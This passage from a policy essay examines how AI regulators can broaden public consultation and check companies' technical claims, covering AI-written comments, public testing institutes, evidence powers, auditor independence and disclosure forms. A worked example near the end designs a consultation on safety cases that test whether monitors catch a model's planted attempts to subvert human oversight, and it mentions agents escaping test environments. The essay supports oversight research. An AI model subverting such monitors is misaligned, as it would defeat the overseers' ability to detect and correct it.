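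Whether that helps depends on how officials choose which comments to consider. Suppose comments from less-educated people typically score 5 out of 10 and those from graduates score 7, and a model adds 1.5 to both. If officials take seriously everything that scores at least 6, they will now consider the first group's comments as well as the second's. Arsenault and Kreps have this kind of threshold in mind. But if officials have time only for the best hundred comments, graduates will still write most of them. The experiment also compared individuals, so it doesn't show whether a trade association with its own data and lawyers gains more from a model than a citizen does.

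The effect of AI writing help also depends on what the model contributes. In *DOCKET*, models commented on real American rules by themselves, and only 18 to 30 per cent of their points matched any that people had made. Their comments were general and lacked the citations and personal experience that people supplied. Most models agreed most often with government commenters, sharing up to 68 per cent of their claims, and least with labour unions, sharing as little as 26 per cent. Telling a model to adopt a persona did not remove the skew. A warehouse worker who asks a chatbot to "write a comment on this rule" may therefore get one closer to the agency's view than to her union's. She would probably do better to describe her own shifts and let the model tidy the prose, which is closer to what participants in the experiment did.

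*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes building this kind of help into the process. Agencies would publish AI-generated explanations alongside each proposed rule, and an interactive form would help people turn a worry into a comment on a particular provision. That could reach people who would never open the rule itself. But the agency would supply both the proposal and the explanation of it. This is the same problem that citizens' juries have with their briefings, but on a far larger scale. An independent body or an opposing group could write a second explanation at little cost.

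Tools that make comments easier to write also make it easier to fake public opinion. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7 to 5 against a rule to phase out gas appliances, and Planning Magazine reports that many people believe AI-generated comments affected the result. This does not seem to be the norm so far. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran 144 comments from two telecommunications proceedings through a detection program, which classed 131 of them as fully human-written. But most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, and fake campaigns are more likely on subjects the public cares about. If officials respond by requiring proof of identity or ignoring short and similar comments, they would mostly lose comments from individuals.

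### Which barrier each design removes

People stay out of AI consultations because participating takes too much time or money, they lack the knowledge, they have never heard of the consultation, or nobody invited them. Most designs remove one or two of these barriers.

| Design | Barrier it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenor funding | Cost | Officials choose their critics, or a few groups take most of the money |
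| Balanced committees | Invitation | Members have equal seats but unequal staff |
| Public advocates | Cost and knowledge | One office decides what the public wants |
| Two-stage consultation | Knowledge, for questions about aims | Officials abandon the aims at the technical stage |
| Citizens' juries and deliberative polls | Attention and invitation, for those selected | Experts frame the choices in the briefing |
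| Independent forums | Invitation | Officials need not respond |
| Language models | Knowledge, but only of how to write a comment | Everyone's comments improve, and fakes become cheaper |

The designs would work better together. A jury could settle how much risk people will accept, for example, and a funded advocate could then defend that answer in the technical stage, after the jury has disbanded. But the company would still know its own test results, and the advocate might not. Of these designs, only a public advocate with the power to demand documents, as California's has, could do much about that.

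## Designs that let public bodies check technical claims

A regulator can hear from every group affected by a rule and still not know whether a company's account of its own model is true. Checking that account requires someone on the public side who can test the model or read the logs, or who at least knows which logs to ask for. Governments can employ such people, give them legal powers, consult independent scientists or license private assessors. They can also ask respondents to describe their evidence in enough detail for opponents to look for flaws in it.

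### Specialists on the public payroll

Britain's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, has $10 million, according to Mint's September 2026 opinion column *AI oversight*. These figures imply that Britain spends more than eight times as much. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the ratio at almost six in July and said the British institute had more than three times the staff. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

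The institute advertises most of its technical jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, outside the usual civil service scale for digital staff. The ordinary American federal scale stops just under $200,000. AI companies can pay senior researchers several times either maximum. Nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). At $250,000 a person for salary and overheads, CAISI's $10 million would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to give CAISI a basis in law, told a hearing that it would eventually need closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from Representative Trahan's office, describes a June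 2026 proposal to authorise that amount and let CAISI pay above the federal scale.

Even if CAISI had more money, the rest of the government could still ignore it. Transformer credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But its tests seem to have had little effect on the administration's 2026 decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It still had no permanent leader in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. By then "Super Intelligence" had replaced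 "AI" in its name, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The ban on publishing matters most for consultations. Suppose a developer tells NIST that its agents cannot escape from a test environment. If CAISI has results that contradict this, other respondents cannot cite them, and readers of the docket would not know they exist. The British institute's findings do reach the public. Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute had found, and none from CAISI.

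The European AI Office is harder to compare. The Commission said in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and policy officers, and part of the Office promotes the use of AI. That year it also sought outside contractors, for about €9 million, to help it assess dangers such as chemical weapons and loss of control. Hiring contractors is quicker than recruiting staff, but it raises the same question that campaigners asked about the consultants on the Code of Practice, since a firm that tests models for the Office may also want work from AI companies.

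Public bodies also lose people to the companies they oversee. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, advises California on how to apply SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. By the time the report came out, one of its thirteen writers had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to the state office that receives incident reports under the law, and a member of its advisory group had joined OpenAI. Nobody has suggested that these moves affected the advice, but state officials may well read submissions from people who helped write the guidance they use.

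Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants experts to come to CAISI for "tours of duty", so he expects them to leave. Turnover has benefits. Christiano presumably knows which records a laboratory keeps because he worked in one, and a specialist who leaves for a company brings it an understanding of what regulators need. The main drawback is lost time. If a specialist takes six months to learn the job and leaves after two years, the public gets eighteen months of full work. American law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, but they can still privately advise a new employer on what to write in consultation replies. A ban could prevent this, but it would make these jobs even harder to fill.

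### Powers to demand evidence

The British institute depends on companies' permission to test their models, so its officials have to consider whether a critical report will lose them access the following year. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions on fifteen measures that would produce evidence about AI, such as registering models or reporting incidents. The EU had nine fully in place. Britain and the United States each had one, the public institute itself.

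Officials in some places can now demand more, although several of the strongest powers exist only in bills.

| Measure | What officials can obtain | Can they have the model tested? | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents and other information needed to check compliance | Yes, by the AI Office or experts it appoints | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
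| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | No | In force since January 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony about possible unfair or deceptive conduct | No | In force |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days' access before release | Only if the developer agrees | In force, but voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Company promises on controls and outside audits | Only by assessors the company hires | Voluntary |
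| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports, assessors' reports | Yes, through licensed private assessors | Proposal |
| MONITOR Act | Evidence for approval before release | Yes, through private assessors | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Access for government evaluators inside companies | Yes, directly | Proposal (discussion draft) |

The AI Act's powers are the strongest that any of these governments can use today. Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model through an interface or the source code. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the main power to demand documents exists to check whether a company is complying, so an official considering whether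 to raise a compute threshold may still have to rely on what companies choose to send her.

SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly summarise the risks of models they use internally. Ziosi describes the approach as "trust but verify", because companies design their own safeguards and public bodies check what they disclose. The checking is the weaker part. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation such as a false statement about risk, but the law gives no official the right to test a model to check such a statement. The law's reports could still improve later consultations, because from January 2027 the emergency office must publish anonymised information about incidents, and another state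 department must advise each year on whether the law's definitions need updating.

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios reported later that month that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Investigators normally keep such material confidential unless they bring a case, so people writing comments now cannot use it. The FTC has another power that suits consultations better. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and three of their large investors about their partnerships, and it published a staff report a year later. An agency that could do the same before proposing a rule could find out what firms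 had left out of their consultation replies.

Three bills described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) would go further. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use. MONITOR would require approval before release. FRONTIER would require the largest developers to undergo outside assessment but would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Only SAFE currently has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

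Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills in January, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

Legal powers are of little use to an agency that lacks the staff to exercise them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for compulsory testing, points out that a testing requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It also notes that government testers could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry, which does not yet exist, because they would have only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

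### The AI Act's scientific panel

Officials who cannot hire enough specialists can draw on outside experts. Article 68 of the AI Act creates a scientific panel to help the AI Office with general-purpose models. The Commission selects the panel's members for their expertise, and they must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. In 2025 the Commission invited applications for up to 60 places, for renewable two-year terms.

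If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which can lead the Office to evaluate the model. It can also ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its own tasks, such as developing test methods and advising on which models pose systemic risk. So if officials wanted evidence about a threshold, a request from the panel could give them a legal reason to demand it that they might not have alone. The Commission may refuse the request, and it decides what to do about an alert.

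The independence rule is strict about ties to companies but doesn't cover other funders. A professor paid by a foundation that campaigns on AI risk meets the condition, while one who advises a small start-up may not. The public declarations help because they let readers see the foundation's funding. Past links to industry are too common to disqualify everyone who has them, so a sensible reading of the rule would exclude only people with current contracts or shares and have the others disclose their links.

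Panel members have other jobs. If 60 experts each gave ten days a year, they would supply 600 days, less than three full-time posts. That is enough time to judge whether a developer's test method is sound, but far too little to repeat the tests.

### Assessors and who pays them

Private assessors could supply the staff time needed to check technical claims. Under the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed "independent verification organisation", which would judge whether the framework was good enough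 and report at least every six months.

Several rules would make these reports harder to distort. The assessor would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not demand changes to a draft that officials had never seen. The report would have to state any limits on the assessor's access. Officials could order a second assessment to reproduce the findings, and they could overrule redactions that were too broad. An assessor would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had failed to fix it.

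Under the bill, the developer would choose and pay its own auditor. The bill bans audit fees that depend on the result and bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, but a developer could still hire a more lenient firm the following year. Because there are so few developers of this size, an auditor might have only two clients, and losing one could cost it half its income.

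An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much auditors' independence matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the arrangement for a random half of nearly 500 plants, and published the results in 2013. The regulator assigned these plants' auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central pool and had some of their measurements repeated. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then cut their pollution.

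Several things changed at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the payment rule alone. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also more routine than judging whether a monitor would catch a deceptive model. Still, random assignment and pooled fees would be easy to copy with a handful of laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, and argues that AI safety claims now rely "entirely" on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. That claim overlooks the British institute but is otherwise mostly accurate.

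The White House accord follows the older pattern. Six companies signed it on 29 September, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that President Trump called the approach "self-policing". The companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), and each can choose its own.

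The FRONTIER bill would give officials 180 days to write the regulations for licensing assessors, including the conflict-of-interest rules, through the usual notice-and-comment consultation. Developers and the firms hoping for licences would have the most detailed opinions on these regulations, and a small agency would have to propose a text, read the replies and finish it within that time.

### Conditions on what respondents submit

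A cheaper reform would be to ask respondents to declare their employer, clients and main sources of money, and whether someone else drafted their reply. The US Supreme Court already asks outside groups that file briefs whether a party's lawyer helped to write them and who else helped to pay for them. The Food and Drug Administration encourages speakers at its advisory hearings to mention any financial relationship with the company whose product is under discussion. An AI regulator would need to ask charities and companies the same questions, or the form would be biased.

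Readers do not discount a declared interest enough, as the coin-jar experiment found, so officials should use the declarations themselves, most obviously to choose reviewers with opposing interests. A developer's claim about costs could go to an independent evaluator, and a campaign group's claim about danger could go to an engineer from industry.

Reviewers need something to review. A regulator could ask respondents who make certain kinds of claim to attach a few facts.

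| Claim | What the respondent would attach |
|---|---|
| "Our model never did this in testing" | Number of trials, how hard testers tried, and any related tests left out of the reply |
| "This threshold would catch dozens of harmless models" | The models, or the method for estimating how many there are |
| "Compliance would cost $5 million" | Staff hours by task, and which tasks the company already performs |
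| "Companies would move abroad" | A comparable past case, or a statement that this is an opinion |

American agencies could not discard replies that ignored the form, because the law requires them to consider comments on a proposed rule. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act rules, ordinary calls for comment are also exempt from White House approval only if agencies do not require commenters to give details about themselves, beyond identification, to receive full consideration. An agency could avoid both problems by making the form optional and promising that independent reviewers would check, and publicly confirm, claims submitted with the requested facts. Companies with good evidence would want that confirmation, so officials could infer that a company that left the form empty might lack such evidence, much as silence is a bad sign in Milgrom's model.

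Evidence rules can also do harm. In January 2021 the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies whose underlying data outsiders could not check. The rule would have weakened the case for clean-air standards, because important research linking air pollution to early deaths relied on confidential medical records. A federal court struck it down within a month.

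Casper and colleagues warn that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can work in the same way. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do (like a ban on a food ingredient), from process rules, which govern how they do it (like a nutrition label requirement). They argue that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules, which help produce the missing evidence. By this reasoning, requiring companies to report incidents should need little proof of past harm, while prohibiting a type of model should need much more.

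The evidence required should also depend on who is responding. A developer can provide a trial count, but an illustrator who writes that she has lost clients to an image generator cannot and should not have to. A regulator that counted only written evidence would also reward companies that wrote little down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against recording dangers in documents that might later reach a court. The form should therefore ask whether a test took place and what it found.

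### Secrets, cost and delay

Companies object that outside reviewers would expose trade secrets. American trade law has handled a similar problem for decades by letting one side's lawyers and consultants in anti-dumping cases read a rival's confidential costs under a protective order. They may not share the figures with their own client, and those who do can lose the right to appear before the agency. An independent evaluator could read a laboratory's test logs on the same terms. This would work less well for an engineer from a competing laboratory, who could not forget a training method after seeing it, so reviewers of technical secrets should not work for a rival.

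Security is a stronger objection. Reviewers with security clearance can handle dangerous material, such as a record of how a model helped with a biological weapon, but secrecy tends to spread beyond such material. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that President Trump's June 2026 order has intelligence and security officials build a classified benchmark to decide which models the government may ask to see early. Hardly anyone outside government can comment on a benchmark they can't read, whereas people can at least argue in public about a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

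The cost of checking falls most heavily on small firms. A $2 million safety assessment is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, and 10 per cent for one with sales of $20 million. When OpenAI called for compulsory testing, The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* observed that such reviews would favour large, well-funded companies. OpenAI also supports compulsory audits, though not all of the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Revenue limits like those in the bill answer most of the objection about small firms, but they miss a small company with a dangerous model.

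Delay is the hardest objection to answer. Every extra round of checking takes weeks, and developers may release new models before a consultation on the old ones ends. Officials can shorten the process by checking only the claims that would change their decision. They can also write rules about methods, such as how many times a company must run a test, because such rules go out of date more slowly than rules about particular capabilities.

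### A worked consultation on safety cases

Suppose a regulator wants developers with annual revenue above $500 million to submit a safety case before they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Among other things, each developer must argue that its monitor, a system that watches the model's actions, would catch an attempt to subvert human oversight. The consultation is mainly about how much evidence to demand. Developers can test a monitor with planted attempts, in which someone deliberately makes a model misbehave. The regulator has technical staff, a legal power to demand documents, and a fund that the eight affected developers pay into.

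| Weeks | Who answers what | Who receives money | What they must disclose | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 40 randomly chosen citizens: how often may a monitor miss a serious attempt? Anyone else may answer too | The citizens, for four days each | Nothing beyond age, region and similar details | A company and a campaign group both review the briefing |
| 7–14 | Anyone: how many planted attempts should a safety case report, and what would they cost? | Two public-interest groups, to hire technical experts | Employers, funders, clients; test conditions for empirical claims | Regulator's staff look for claims that could change the rule |
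| 15–20 | The people behind those claims: can you show us? | Two independent scientists, for 20 days each | Current and recent interests | The scientists, and an expert with opposing interests |
| 21–24 | All respondents: what did the checkers get wrong? | The same two groups | Any change in interests | Regulator's staff |
| 25–30 | Nobody; the regulator decides and publishes | Nobody | Private meetings held since week 1 | Courts, if someone sues |

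Paying the citizens $150 a day, each group $150,000 and the scientists $1,500 a day would total $384,000, or $48,000 per developer. The regulator's staff and the venue would cost extra.

The citizens decide that a monitor should miss no more than one serious attempt in a hundred. By the rule of three, the monitor must catch about 300 independent planted attempts without a miss to support that figure, and officials put the exact number, 299, in the draft rule.

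A developer replies that 299 attempts are impractical because each takes an engineer a week to design. At $10,000 a week, it estimates a cost of $3 million, and a delay of 30 weeks with a team of ten. It proposes 59 attempts, which would support a claim that the miss rate is below 5 per cent. A campaign group asks for 2,995, which would support a claim that it is below 0.1 per cent. An association of small firms wants to keep the revenue limit.

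The developer's cost estimate could change the rule, so the regulator demands the work records from its last safety test. An evaluator hired by a campaign group, one of the scientists and the developer's engineer read the records in a secure room. The evaluator may not copy them or tell the group what they contain. The three then write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree on, as expert witnesses do in Australian courts. They agree that a new type of attempt does take about a week to design, but that an engineer can produce variations on it in minutes. They disagree about how much the variations add, since a monitor that catches one version may nearly always catch the others.

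The regulator publishes the joint statement without the confidential figures, and respondents have four weeks to reply. The regulator then settles on 60 types with five variations each. These 300 attempts cost about $600,000, or six weeks of work for a team of ten. The published reasons include a line for each claim the checkers examined and each request for a different number.

| Who asked for what | Evidence | Decision and reason |
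|---|---|---|
| Developer: 59 attempts, because 299 would cost $3 million | Work records, checked in private | Rejected in part. The cost comes from new types, and the rule now requires 60 |
| Campaign group: 2,995 attempts | A correct calculation, but no evidence on cost | Rejected. The citizens' panel accepted a higher miss rate |
| Association of small firms: keep the $500 million limit | Members' revenue and staffing | Accepted. The cost would be out of proportion for small firms |

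The regulator also has to admit in its reasons that, if the variations add no evidence, 60 types can show only that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent, not the 1 per cent that the citizens wanted. It explains that using 299 separate types would have delayed each release by 30 weeks. It also sets a date, 18 months later, when developers must report how often their monitors missed real attempts that came to light by other means. If that rate is above 1 per cent, the regulator will reconsider the number of types.
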